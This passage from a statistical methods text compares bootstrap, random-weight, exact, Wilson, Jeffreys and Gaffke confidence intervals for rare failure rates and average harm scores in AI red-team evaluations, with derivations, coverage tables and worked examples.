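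Owen's simulations do not fill this gap, because none of the seven distributions tested took only two values. For ten observations from an exponential distribution, the nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 94.2% with ordinary resampling, 93.1% with beta weights and 89.4% with exponential weights. The beta-weight intervals were on average about a fifth shorter than the ordinary ones. For Poisson counts with mean 1, beta weights gave coverage slightly above 95% at sample sizes from 10 to 20. Owen concludes that analysts with discrete data should avoid weights that can be zero.

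Applying the formula to 300 attempts gives these upper limits for two-sided 95% intervals.

| Observed failures | Ordinary bootstrap t | Beta weights | Exponential weights | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 8.8% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2 | infinite | 3.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 3 | infinite | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.2% | 3.4% |

With beta weights, a model that failed once gets a limit more than twice as high as a model that failed three times. The single failed attempt often has a weight so close to zero that t* becomes very large, a milder form of the infinite-interval problem. The limits become sensible at three failures, the same number as in Owen's theorem. Exponential weights give limits closer to the exact ones, but slightly below them when there are two or more failures. Neither choice of weights helps when there are no failures, because Owen's convention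 is to return the single point zero.

### Software and use in language-model evaluation

Greifer (2026) describes *fwb*, an R package for bootstrapping with random weights. Its interface follows that of R's standard bootstrap package. The user supplies the data and a function that computes the estimate from a set of weights, and *fwb* generates the weights, repeats the computation and builds the interval. Greifer designed it for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, whereas the older package *bayesboot* presents its output as a Bayesian posterior.

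The package defaults to exponential weights with 999 replicates, according to its documentation, *Fractional Weighted Bootstrap*. Users can choose any other family in the table of weights above except JMP's, or give each cluster of related observations a single weight. The software cannot check whether the user's function applies the weights correctly, and a function that ignores them would return the same estimate in every replicate.

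The choice of weights is separate from the choice of interval. Greifer lists normal, percentile, bias-corrected percentile and BCa intervals (which also correct for skewness), but not the bootstrap t. A percentile interval computed with beta weights in *fwb* is therefore not Owen's method, and Owen's results don't carry over to it. Greifer also notes in the documentation that the general performance of the alternative weights needs more research.

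In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) use Dirichlet weights to measure uncertainty in scores on their benchmark of 224 tasks in workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. For each language model, they average each task's score over three runs, draw one random weight per task, and divide the weighted points earned by the weighted points available. They repeat the weighting 10,000 times. The best of nine models scored 88.1 out of 100, with a 95% interval of about ±2.4, and the worst scored 38.0. Neither success nor failure was rare, so these results don't show how the weights behave with three failures in 300 attempts.

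Pysklo and colleagues also compare results with and without software documentation in the prompt. They apply the same task weights to both conditions in each draw, which preserves the pairing, and report the share of draws in which documentation improved the score. Testers could compare two models on the same list of attacks this way, but the result can be badly misleading when failures are rare. Suppose an older model fails on one of 300 attacks and a newer one on none. The older model's weighted failure rate is higher in every draw, because the failed attack always has a positive weight. Testers would therefore report a 100% probability that the newer model is safer, even though a single failure would be equally likely to come from either model if the two were equally safe.

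## The interval random weights give for a single failure rate

For a single failure rate, testers can get the random-weight interval from a formula, without drawing any weights. The same formula gives the interval's coverage.

### A beta distribution in place of simulation

With x failures in n attempts, the weighted failure rate is the sum of the failed attempts' exponential draws divided by the sum of all the draws. A sum of x independent exponential draws follows the gamma distribution with shape x, and the draws for the harmless attempts add up to an independent gamma variable with shape n − x. The first sum divided by the total of both follows a beta distribution:

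weighted failure rate ~ Beta(x, n − x).

Cutting a stick of length 1 at n − 1 random points gives n pieces with the same distribution as the n shares. If the pieces for the x failed attempts come first, the weighted rate is the position of the x-th cut.

For 3 failures in 300 attempts, the 95% percentile interval runs from 0.21% to 2.40%, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta(3, 297). Any statistics package can compute these quantiles directly, and simulating them only adds noise. With 999 sets of weights, the simulated upper limit has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points, so two analysts with the same data could easily report upper limits of 2.3% and 2.5%. The gamma weights in JMP Pro lead to Beta(2.99, 296.01) instead, which gives the same limits to two decimal places.

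### An upper limit with one failure missing

The exact upper limit for x failures in n attempts is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). Replacing x with x − 1 and n with n − 1 turns this into Beta(x, n − x), the distribution of the weighted rate. The random-weight upper limit therefore equals the exact upper limit for one fewer failure and one fewer attempt. For example, the random-weight upper limit for 3 failures in 300 attempts is the exact upper limit for 2 failures in 299.

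The lower limit does not have this problem. The exact lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), so the random-weight lower limit equals the exact lower limit for x failures in n − 1 attempts. With 300 attempts, the difference is negligible.

When failures are rare, multiplying the limits by the number of attempts, n, gives a range of expected failures that hardly depends on n. The beta quantiles become quantiles of the gamma distribution with shape x, and the ordinary bootstrap's limits become quantiles of the Poisson distribution with mean x. Dividing any entry in this table by n gives the corresponding rate.

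| Observed failures | Ordinary bootstrap | Random weights | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0.03 to 3.69 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 0 to 5 | 0.24 to 5.57 | 0.24 to 7.22 |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 0.62 to 7.22 | 0.62 to 8.77 |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 1.62 to 10.24 | 1.62 to 11.67 |
| 10 | 4 to 17 | 4.80 to 17.08 | 4.80 to 18.39 |

Random weights mainly improve the lower limit, which is no longer zero after one, two or three failures. The upper limit, which matters more for a release decision, rises only slightly. It is 34% below the exact limit after one failure, 18% below after three and 7% below after ten.

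The random-weight upper limit is still lower than the exact one at a higher confidence level. Nazeri and colleagues used 99% intervals in their example with four harmful responses. At that level, the upper limit for four failures is 10.98 expected failures with random weights and 12.59 with the exact method.

### Why one-sided coverage cannot exceed 95%

The one-sided 95% percentile limit covers the true rate at most 95% of the time in the Poisson limit, where n is large and the expected number of failures λ = np stays fixed. To show this, let X be the number of failures in a new evaluation, and let q be the smallest whole number for which P(X ≤ q) is at least 5%.

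1. After x failures, the upper limit is the number of expected failures at which seeing x − 1 or fewer would have a probability of 5%.
2. That probability falls as the number of expected failures rises. The limit is therefore at or above λ only if, at the true λ, P(X ≤ x − 1) is at least 5%.
3. By the definition of q, this requires x − 1 to be at least q.
4. The limit is therefore too low whenever x is q or less. This happens with probability P(X ≤ q), which is at least 5%.

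The argument covers evaluations with no failures, where the limit is zero. It also holds at any other confidence level, with the matching error rate in place of 5%.

The exact limit uses "x or fewer" instead of "x − 1 or fewer" in step 1, so it is too low only when x is below q, which happens less than 5% of the time. The random-weight limit is also too low when x = q, and that one extra count brings its coverage below 95%, while the exact limit's coverage stays above 95%.

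| Expected failures | One-sided coverage, random weights | One-sided coverage, exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | 93% | 97% |

Coverage drops between 2 and 3 expected failures because the limit for one observed failure is 2.996. Just below that value, the limit is too low only after evaluations with no failures, and coverage is 95%. Just above it, the limit is also too low after evaluations with one failure, and coverage is 80%. Similar but progressively smaller drops occur at higher values, and coverage is still only 91% just above 15.7 expected failures.

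These figures are nearly the same at realistic sample sizes. With 300 attempts and a true rate of 1%, one observed failure gives a one-sided limit of 0.997%, just under the true rate, and coverage is 80.2%. For finite n, coverage can exceed 95%, but only by a small fraction of a percentage point when failures are rare.

### Two-sided coverage and evaluations that saw a failure

The two-sided interval can also miss the true rate because its lower limit is too high. The next table gives its coverage in the Poisson limit. Only the column headed "Random weights, at least one failure" leaves out evaluations with no failures.

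| Expected failures | Ordinary bootstrap | Random weights | Random weights, at least one failure | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 61% | 97% | 98% |
| 2 | 86% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 3.5 | 85% | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 | 91% | 89% | 90% | 96% |

Neither method is better at every rate. At 1, 2, 3 and 4 expected failures, the ordinary bootstrap covers the true rate slightly more often than random weights do. One reason is that its lower limits are lower, so its intervals are more likely to cover the true rate in evaluations with unusually many failures. The other is that its limits are whole numbers, which helps when the expected number of failures is also whole. After one failure, its upper limit is exactly 3, which covers a true value of 3 but not 3.01. At 3.5 expected failures, the ordinary bootstrap interval after one failure therefore misses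 the true value, while the random-weight interval, with an upper limit of 3.69, still covers it.

With 1 expected failure, the interval covers the true rate in 61% of all evaluations and in 97% of those with at least one failure. The figures differ because 37% of evaluations have no failures, and their interval contains only zero, so it misses the true rate. The remaining evaluations have at least the average number of failures, so their upper limits are comparatively high. The coverage that Xu and colleagues report for product lifetimes also excludes samples with no failures.

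Testers might plan to use random weights when they see a failure and the exact limit when they see none. Coverage then depends on the combined rule. In 300 attempts, the two-sided upper limit would be 1.22% after no failures and 1.23% after one, so finding a successful attack would barely change the reported limit. With 3 expected failures, one-sided coverage would still be 80%, because the one-sided limits after zero and one failure are both just below the true rate. The next section covers adding an artificial failure before weighting, which changes the limit after every count.

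### Why more attempts alone do not help

A bootstrap method is consistent if the variation it produces approaches the estimate's real sampling variation as the sample grows. Neither the ordinary bootstrap nor the random-weight bootstrap is consistent for a failure rate if the expected number of failures stays fixed while the number of attempts grows. The expected number would stay fixed if developers halved a model's failure rate each time testers doubled the size of the evaluation.

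If the expected number of failures stays at 3, the observed count has a standard deviation of about 1.73, however many attempts the testers make. Both bootstraps depend only on the observed count x, and both give a standard deviation of about √x. About 15% of evaluations have one failure and give a standard deviation of 1, 10% have five and give 2.24, and 5% have none and give 0. These percentages are nearly the same for 300 attempts and for 30 million, so the bootstrap distribution does not converge to the correct one as the number of attempts grows.

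Mammen (1992), in *Bootstrap, wild bootstrap, and asymptotic normality*, proved a general version of this result. For an average of independent observations, the ordinary bootstrap is consistent if and only if the normal approximation with an estimated variance works. Mammen's counterexample is an event that occurs with probability 1/n in each of n observations. The number of events approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so about 37% of samples contain no event, and every resample from those samples is all zeros. The review *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) calls Mammen's conditions less general than earlier ones but much more useful.

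The theorem also applies to random weights. Mammen considers wild bootstraps, which multiply each observation's deviation from the sample mean by an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. They are consistent under exactly the same conditions as the ordinary bootstrap. An exponential weight minus 1 has mean 0 and variance 1, so it qualifies. The weighted failure rate minus the observed one is

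(1/n) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(yᵢ − p̂) / w̄,

where wᵢ is the exponential draw for attempt i and w̄ is the average draw. This is a wild bootstrap divided by w̄, which approaches 1 as n grows. Positive weights therefore prevent zero-failure resamples without making the bootstrap consistent in any situation where ordinary resampling is not.

Janssen and Pauls (2003), in *How do bootstrap and permutation tests work?*, reached a similar conclusion for a broader class of methods that includes the weighted bootstrap. They found that a central limit theorem is required except when symmetric variables are resampled with random signs. That exception doesn't apply here, because rare failures are far from symmetric and the weights are positive. Janssen (2005), in *Resampling Student's t-Type Statistics*, extended the theory to studentized estimates, with the Bayesian bootstrap as one example. Those results are also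 central limit theorems, so they guarantee nothing for a small, fixed number of failures.

If the failure rate stays fixed instead, more attempts bring more failures and both bootstraps become consistent. In 3,000 attempts, the expected number of failures is 30 at a true rate of 1% and 3 at a true rate of 0.1%. The Poisson and normal distributions are much closer when 30 failures are expected than when 3 are.

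### Correcting for bias

The percentile interval has a low upper limit partly because the weighted rates are skewed, with most below the observed rate and a few far above it. The bias-corrected percentile interval, which Xu and colleagues used in their simulations, measures this imbalance and uses different quantiles to compensate. It assumes that the observed rate tends to fall below the true rate just as the weighted rates tend to fall below the observed rate.

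With one observed failure, the calculation in expected failures is as follows.

1. Find the share of weighted estimates below the original estimate. The estimates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so this share is 1 − e^(−1), or 63.2%.
2. Find the point on a standard normal distribution with 63.2% of the probability below it, which is 0.3375.
3. Double this to get 0.675, and add it to the usual −1.96 and 1.96. The results are −1.285 and 2.635.
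4. Convert these back to probabilities, 9.94% and 99.58%.
5. Read those two quantiles from the weighted estimates. They are 0.10 and 5.47.

The plain percentile interval runs from 0.03 to 3.69 and the exact one from 0.03 to 5.57. The correction moves the upper limit most of the way from 3.69 to 5.57, but it also makes the lower limit about four times as high. If the true expected number of failures were just under 0.10, about 10% of evaluations would contain at least one failure and give a corrected lower limit above the true value. With the exact method, this happens in at most 2.5% of evaluations. The higher error rate would matter mainly to someone trying to prove that a model exceeds an agreed threshold.

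For 3 failures in 300 attempts, the corrected interval is 0.29% to 2.80%, compared with 0.21% to 2.89% for the exact method. At 3 expected failures, the corrected one-sided limit covers the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the uncorrected limit. Its coverage stays above 93.8% between 3 and 10 expected failures. The correction doesn't improve coverage at 1 or 2 expected failures, because all the misses there come from evaluations with no failures, where every weighted estimate is zero and so every quantile is too.

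This correction is better defined with random weights than with the ordinary bootstrap. Xu and colleagues count the estimates strictly below the original one, while JMP's *Statistical Details for Bootstrapping* (2021) also counts estimates equal to it. The two definitions agree for continuous weights, which almost never produce an estimate equal to the original. But ordinary resamples of 3 failures in 300 attempts exactly reproduce the observed rate 23% of the time, so the corrected upper limit is 2.0% under Xu and colleagues' definition and 3.0% under JMP's.

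The correction uses quantiles far out in the tail. With one failure and 999 sets of weights, the upper limit depends on roughly the four largest estimates, so a simulated limit is unstable. For a single rate, analysts can avoid this by computing the corrected quantiles directly from Beta(x, n − x).

### Comparison with the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals

The Jeffreys interval is a Bayesian interval whose prior is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a harmless attempt to the data. Its limits are quantiles of Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The random-weight distribution adds nothing to either count, and a uniform prior adds one to each. In the Poisson limit, where n is large and failures are rare, 3 observed failures give an upper limit of 7.22 expected failures with random weights, 8.01 with the Jeffreys prior and 8.77 with the uniform prior. The uniform prior's upper limit then equals that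 of the exact interval.

The Wilson interval has no such interpretation, but it produces similar upper limits. These are 95% two-sided intervals in expected failures.

| Method | 1 observed failure | 3 observed failures | 10 observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, percentile | 0.03 to 3.69 | 0.62 to 7.22 | 4.80 to 17.08 |
| Random weights, bias-corrected | 0.10 to 5.47 | 0.87 to 8.48 | 5.21 to 18.05 |
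| Jeffreys | 0.11 to 4.67 | 0.84 to 8.01 | 5.14 to 17.74 |
| Wilson | 0.18 to 5.66 | 1.02 to 8.82 | 5.43 to 18.41 |
| Exact | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 4.80 to 18.39 |

The intervals differ most when an evaluation has exactly one failure. If the expected number of failures is 5, this happens in about 3.4% of evaluations. The percentile and Jeffreys upper limits then fall below 5, while the other three do not. The bias-corrected interval is close to the established ones whenever there is at least one failure, but it has no advantage over them for a single rate. The exact interval is just as easy to compute and has guaranteed coverage.

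Simulations of small language-model evaluations are consistent with this ranking. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared interval methods on artificial pass-or-fail data with 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Its coverage figures include evaluations in which every item passed or every item failed. The main results for nominal 95% intervals were as follows:

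| Method | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst setting | Average width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 |
| Random weights | 83.8% | 15.2% | 18.2 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 |

Random weights did slightly better than ordinary resampling on average and slightly worse in the worst setting. The BCa interval, which corrects ordinary resampling for bias and skewness, covered the true rate only 82.4% of the time. In small samples that Arawjo drew from real benchmark results, where rates were generally less extreme, coverage was 91.7% for random weights and 95.8% for Wilson. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

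That threshold is too lenient when failures are rare. At 100 items, random weights averaged 93.1% coverage in Arawjo's artificial data, but most of the pass rates in that average produce plenty of both passes and failures. For a 2% failure rate, the beta formula gives 85% coverage at the same sample size. At a 0.5% failure rate, 400 attempts would produce the same 2 expected failures, and coverage would still be about 85%.

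## Evaluations with no observed failure and the added worst-case observation

If testers make 300 attempts and every output is harmless, every weighted failure rate is zero and the interval is [0, 0]. This result, read as a Bayesian posterior, assigns 100% probability to a failure rate of zero.

A model can easily pass an evaluation with no observed failure and still have a failure rate above zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that, at a true failure rate of 0.1%, 59.4% of evaluations with 520 independent attempts would show no failure, as would 12.2% of those with 2,100 attempts.

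### Treating an unseen failure as impossible

Rubin saw this weakness in the 1981 paper that introduced exponential weights. *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*, by Aitkin, quotes two questions from that paper. The first is whether it is reasonable to assume that the sample contains every value that could occur. The second is whether values close to each other should have similar probabilities, which the method does not require. Only the first question matters for pass-or-fail grades.

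That question also applies to ordinary resampling. *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data*, a response to Aitkin, quotes Rubin's remark that both kinds of bootstrap "operate under this assumption".

Aitkin describes a 1988 reply by Banks, who spread the random weight of each observed value evenly over the unobserved values just below it, down to the next observed value. This fills the gaps in the data but never goes beyond the largest value in the sample. If all the grades are zero, there are no gaps to fill. If a few are higher, the method moves some of their weight down toward zero, which is the wrong direction for a cautious upper limit.

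Aitkin replied with a simulation that drew 1,000 samples of 40 from the family incomes of 648 households and computed nominal 95% intervals for the average income. Coverage was 92.7% for random weights, 93.3% for ordinary resampling and 94.5% for an interval based on the normal distribution. A prior that spread the weight of one extra observation across the observed range had slightly lower coverage, at 92.5%. The random-weight prior, which rules out unseen values, did best of the priors in the study.

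These results are good evidence for incomes, because a sample of 40 contains many different values and missing one has little effect on the average. In a red-team evaluation with no failures, the missing value accounts for all of the harm. The simulation also did not test putting weight above the largest observed value, which an all-harmless evaluation needs.

### The exact limit and the rule of three

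The exact upper limit needs no observed failure. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all turn out harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 attempts, the limit is 0.99%. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, the limit is close to 3/n for large n. This approximation is known as the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It slightly overstates the limit, giving 1.00% instead of 0.99% for 300 attempts and 10% instead of 9.5% for 30.

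Kaur applies the exact formula to the sizes of two public test sets. No failures in 520 attempts, the size of the AdvBench list of adversarial prompts, would give a limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. No failures in 2,100 attempts, the size of a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, would give 0.14%, or about 1 in 701. These limits are calculated from the sizes alone and aren't results for a particular model. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a failure there would be a wrong answer, not a successful attack.

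These are one-sided limits. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the rule of three becomes 3.69/n.

After 300 attempts with no failures, no method with guaranteed 95% coverage can give a one-sided upper limit below 0.99%. Suppose a method gave 0.6%. If the true rate were 0.8%, about 9% of evaluations would have no failures, and the limit would be too low in all of them, which exceeds the 5% error rate that the guarantee allows. The same argument applies to any other limit below 0.99%. A tighter limit requires more attempts, outside information about the model or a weaker guarantee.

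### Priors when there are no failures

A Bayesian prior can bring in outside information. With no observed failures, the upper limit depends heavily on how many failures the prior adds to the data. The uniform prior adds one, the Jeffreys prior adds half, and random weights add none. The table gives one-sided 95% upper limits, first in expected failures when n is large and then as rates. The row for a tenth of a failure is included for illustration and does not correspond to a standard prior.

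| Prior or method | Expected failures | 300 attempts | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, nothing added | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prior worth a tenth of a failure | 0.58 | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.92 | 0.64% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Uniform prior | 3.00 | 0.99% | 0.57% | 0.14% |
| Exact limit | 3.00 | 0.99% | 0.57% | 0.14% |

The data are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the prior. The Jeffreys limit is about a third lower than the exact one because its prior puts more weight on rates very close to zero. That may be reasonable if an earlier version of the model rarely failed. But if the true expected number of failures is just above 1.92, almost 15% of evaluations will have no failures and produce a Jeffreys limit that is too low, compared with the nominal 5%.

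For 300 attempts, the limit under a uniform prior is 1 − 0.05^(1/301), and the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/300). An analyst who prefers a Bayesian interval can therefore use the uniform prior at zero failures and lose almost no coverage.

### Adding one observation before weighting

The analyst can get the exact upper limit from random weights by first adding one artificial worst possible result to the data, which is a failure (a grade of 1) when grades are pass-or-fail. The analyst then weights all n + 1 grades in the usual way. The 95% quantile of the weighted rates is the one-sided limit, and the 97.5% quantile is the upper end of a two-sided interval.

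Adding the worst-case observation to an evaluation with x observed failures gives x + 1 failures and n − x harmless attempts. The weighted failure rate then follows Beta(x + 1, n − x) instead of the Beta(x, n − x) that random weights give without the added observation. The quantiles of Beta(x + 1, n − x) are exactly the Clopper-Pearson upper limits.

For the lower limit, the analyst adds one harmless attempt instead. The data then contain x failures and n − x + 1 harmless attempts, so the weighted rate follows Beta(x, n − x + 1), which gives the Clopper-Pearson lower limit.

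When all n observed attempts are harmless, the weighted rate is the artificial failure's share of the total weight. This share has the same distribution as the length of one piece of a unit-length stick broken at n random points, so the chance that it exceeds t is (1 − t)ⁿ. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives the same equation as the exact limit.

The two limits need separate calculations. If the analyst adds both artificial attempts at once, the weighted rate follows Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), the posterior for a uniform prior. This raises the lower limit, and the interval loses its coverage guarantee. The reported failure rate excludes the artificial attempts and remains x/n.

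Adding a failure before ordinary resampling does not work as well. After 300 harmless outputs, the data would contain one failure in 301 attempts, and the 97.5% quantile of the resampled rates would be 3/301, or 1.00%, which is below the exact two-sided limit of 1.22%. If the true rate were 1.1%, then 3.6% of evaluations would have no failures and give a limit that is too low, more than the 2.5% that a two-sided interval allows.

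### Graded harm scores

For a single failure rate, this procedure only reproduces an interval that testers could compute from a formula. It is more useful when graders score outputs on a scale, such as 0 for a harmless response, 0.5 for a partly harmful one and 1 for a fully harmful one. Testers then need to estimate the average harm score over the population of attempts, and the exact interval for pass-or-fail data no longer applies.

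The Gaffke interval uses the same procedure for these scores. For the upper limit, the analyst adds a score of 1, weights the n + 1 scores with random shares, and takes a high quantile of the weighted averages. For the lower limit, the analyst adds a score of 0 instead and takes a low quantile.

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, independently found the same upper limit and explained why one extra observation should be added.

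1. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 at n random points, which produces n + 1 pieces. These represent the unknown probabilities of a score falling below the lowest observed one, between each pair of neighbors, and above the highest.
3. Put each probability at the top of its gap, because this makes the average harm as high as possible. The probability above the highest observed score goes to the maximum score of 1.
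4. Compute the average harm, repeat with new random cuts, and take the 95% quantile.

There is one more gap than there are scores, and the worst case for the last gap is the maximum possible score. The artificial observation at that score therefore represents harm worse than any the testers saw. Adding it addresses Rubin's objection without requiring the analyst to decide how likely each unseen score is.

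### From a conjecture to a theorem

This argument makes the method plausible but does not prove that the limit has 95% coverage. The question had been open since 2005, when Gaffke conjectured in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean* that a related test was valid for samples of any size.

Gaffke had a proof for samples of up to two observations, along with numerical evidence and a large-sample result. There was good reason for caution about larger samples, because a similar statistic from earlier work by Wang and Zhao, also valid for one or two observations, turned out to reject too often for three or more.

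Learned-Miller and Thomas proved coverage for scores with only two possible values, one of which is the maximum, such as pass-or-fail grades. They considered such data a likely place for the method to fail, because a sample can easily miss the higher value. They also ran extensive simulations with other distributions and found no violation, but left the general case as a conjecture.

Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, proved Gaffke's conjecture in July 2026. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent variables that are never negative, and let D₀, D₁, …, Dₙ be n + 1 random shares from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. For observed values z₁, …, zₙ, define

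K(z) = P(z₁D₁ + … + zₙDₙ ≤ 1),

where only the shares are random. The theorem says that if every Zᵢ has a mean of at most 1, the probability that K(Z) is α or less is at most α. K is therefore a valid p-value for the hypothesis that none of the means is above 1, whatever the sample size or the shape of the distributions.

To get an upper limit on average harm, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, apply the test to harmlessness. If Xᵢ is the harm score of attempt i and θ is a candidate for the average harm, set

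Zᵢ = (1 − Xᵢ)/(1 − θ).

If the true average harm is θ or more, each Zᵢ has a mean of at most 1, so the theorem applies. Multiplying both sides of the inequality inside K by 1 − θ, and using the fact that the shares add up to 1, gives

K = P(D₀ + X₁D₁ + … + XₙDₙ ≥ θ).

The left side of the inequality is the weighted average after adding a score of 1 with weight D₀. The test rejects θ at the 5% level if at most 5% of these weighted averages are θ or higher. It keeps the rates below their 95% quantile, which is the Gaffke upper limit. When the true average is θ, the test rejects it at most 5% of the time by the theorem, so the limit has at least 95% coverage.

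### An example with partial harm

Suppose 300 attempts produce 297 scores of 0, two of 0.5 and one of 1. The average harm score is 2/300, or 0.67%.

With plain random weights, the weighted average is roughly the sum of one exponential variable and half of each of two others, divided by 300. The 95% quantile of that sum is 4.34, which gives an upper limit of about 1.45%. Adding a score of 1 adds another full exponential variable to the sum, which raises the quantile to 5.99 and the limit to about 2.0%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the random total of the weights, lowers these limits to 1.44% and 1.98%.

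The testers could also turn the scores into pass-or-fail grades and use the Clopper-Pearson limit, but this changes the question.

| Treatment of the 300 scores | What the limit applies to | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random weights | Average harm score | 1.44% |
| Random weights with one added score of 1 | Average harm score | 1.98% |
| Every score above 0 counts as a failure | Rate of any harm | 2.56% |
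| Only a score of 1 counts as a failure | Rate of full harm | 1.57% |

The limit of 2.56% is also valid for the average harm score, because no output scores above 1. The Gaffke limit is lower because it takes into account that two of the three harmful outputs were only partly harmful. However, an average counts two half-harmful outputs the same as one fully harmful output. If only full harm matters for a release decision, the testers need the limit in the last row, even though it is lower here.

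Two samples with the same average can have different upper limits, because an average that depends on one extreme score is more uncertain. For example, two samples of 300 scores can both average 0.33%, but the upper limit is 1.57% for one score of 1 and 299 zeros, and 1.44% for two scores of 0.5 and 298 zeros.

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides Python and R packages, both called *gaffke*, and a web page that computes the interval. The user enters the possible scores and their counts, which in this example would be 297, 2 and 1. The function returns a two-sided interval with equal error on both sides, so a one-sided 95% upper limit requires setting alpha to 0.10 and reading only the upper end.

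The packages compute the quantiles by numerical integration instead of drawing random weights, so there is no simulation noise. In Abraham's tests, the limits matched exact references to within 10⁻¹² of the score range, and computing an interval took less than a millisecond for any sample size. Analysts can also append a score of 1 to the data and use general random-weight software. They would then have to use a plain percentile, because the theorem does not cover a bias-corrected one, and ignore the software's point estimate, which would include the added score.

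### Coverage and width compared with other intervals

Any method can have high coverage if its intervals are wide enough. Abraham therefore compared the coverage and width of the Gaffke interval and eight others, using scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. He computed coverage by listing every possible outcome for each of 3,321 ways of dividing the probability among the three scores, at sample sizes of 5, 10 and 30. These are the results for nominal 95% intervals with 30 observations.

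| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width, in percentage points of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 26.8 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 32.3 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 42.6 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 47.0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 84.7 |
| Student t | 31.4% | 25.1 |
| Normal approximation | 31.4% | 23.7 |
| Profile likelihood | 49.3% | 23.6 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% | 23.4 |

The first five methods have coverage guarantees. The betting interval is based on how much a gambler could win by betting against a candidate average. Abraham attributes its 94.6% coverage to approximations in the calculation. The Gaffke interval was the narrowest of the five at every sample size. It was 17% narrower than the betting interval with 30 observations and 20% narrower with 10.

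The normal approximation's figure is only 31.4% because of samples in which all the scores are equal. Abraham's grid includes distributions in which one score in 80 differs from the rest. A sample of 30 from such a distribution contains at least one different score with probability 1 − (79/80)³⁰, or 31.4%. When all the scores are equal, the interval has zero width and misses the true average. Plain random weights were not in the comparison, but they also give a zero-width interval in those samples, so they cannot do better for these distributions.

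The Jeffreys result looks worse than it is for a safety decision, because some of the interval's misses overstate the harm. The grid includes distributions in which every score is 0. For these, the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval is slightly above zero, so the interval never contains the true average.

Most distributions in the grid have averages far from zero, so the table shows little about how much narrower the Gaffke interval is when harm is rare. A direct calculation shows larger differences. After 300 harmless outputs, the one-sided limit is 7.1% from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how little the scores vary, and 0.99% from Gaffke's method. Ming and colleagues also study an optimized betting method, which gives the same limit as Gaffke's when every output is harmless. For 3 failures in 300 attempts, its limit is 3.1%, compared with 2.56% for Gaffke's.

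Ming and colleagues prove that, for any set of scores, the Gaffke interval lies within the interval from their earlier SymPol method, which lies within the optimized betting interval. In their simulations, the Gaffke interval was also narrower than an interval by Austern and Mackey that has the same large-sample width. For pass-or-fail data with a 10% rate and 100 observations, the Gaffke interval averaged 12.7 percentage points wide and the Austern and Mackey interval averaged 22.3.

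### Efficiency and possible improvements

The coverage guarantee adds almost no width when the sample is large. Ming and colleagues prove that, at a fixed confidence level, the ratio of the Gaffke interval's width to the normal interval's approaches 1 as n grows. They also prove, in two settings where the confidence level rises toward 100% as the sample grows, that no method with the same guarantee can be narrower by a fixed proportion in the limit. They call the Gaffke interval triply efficient and know of no other interval with all three properties.

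Like the large-sample results for plain random weights, these theorems do not show how the interval performs after only three failures.

Ming and colleagues show that the interval is inadmissible for small samples, meaning that another valid interval is never wider and is sometimes narrower. They construct such an interval for every sample size from three upward and measure how much narrower it is with samples of 3, 5 and 10 observations. In 10,000 samples from each of three ordinary continuous distributions, they found no reduction in width. For a distribution they designed to show a reduction, the average width fell by at most 0.002%.

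The improvement by Ming and colleagues does not change the limits for a typical red-team evaluation. The new upper limit differs from Gaffke's only if Gaffke's is above 55/56, or 98.2%, and the new lower limit is the same whenever at least two scores are 0. With 297 harmless outputs in 300 attempts, both limits are unchanged. A different construction might still help, since they do not rule out larger improvements.

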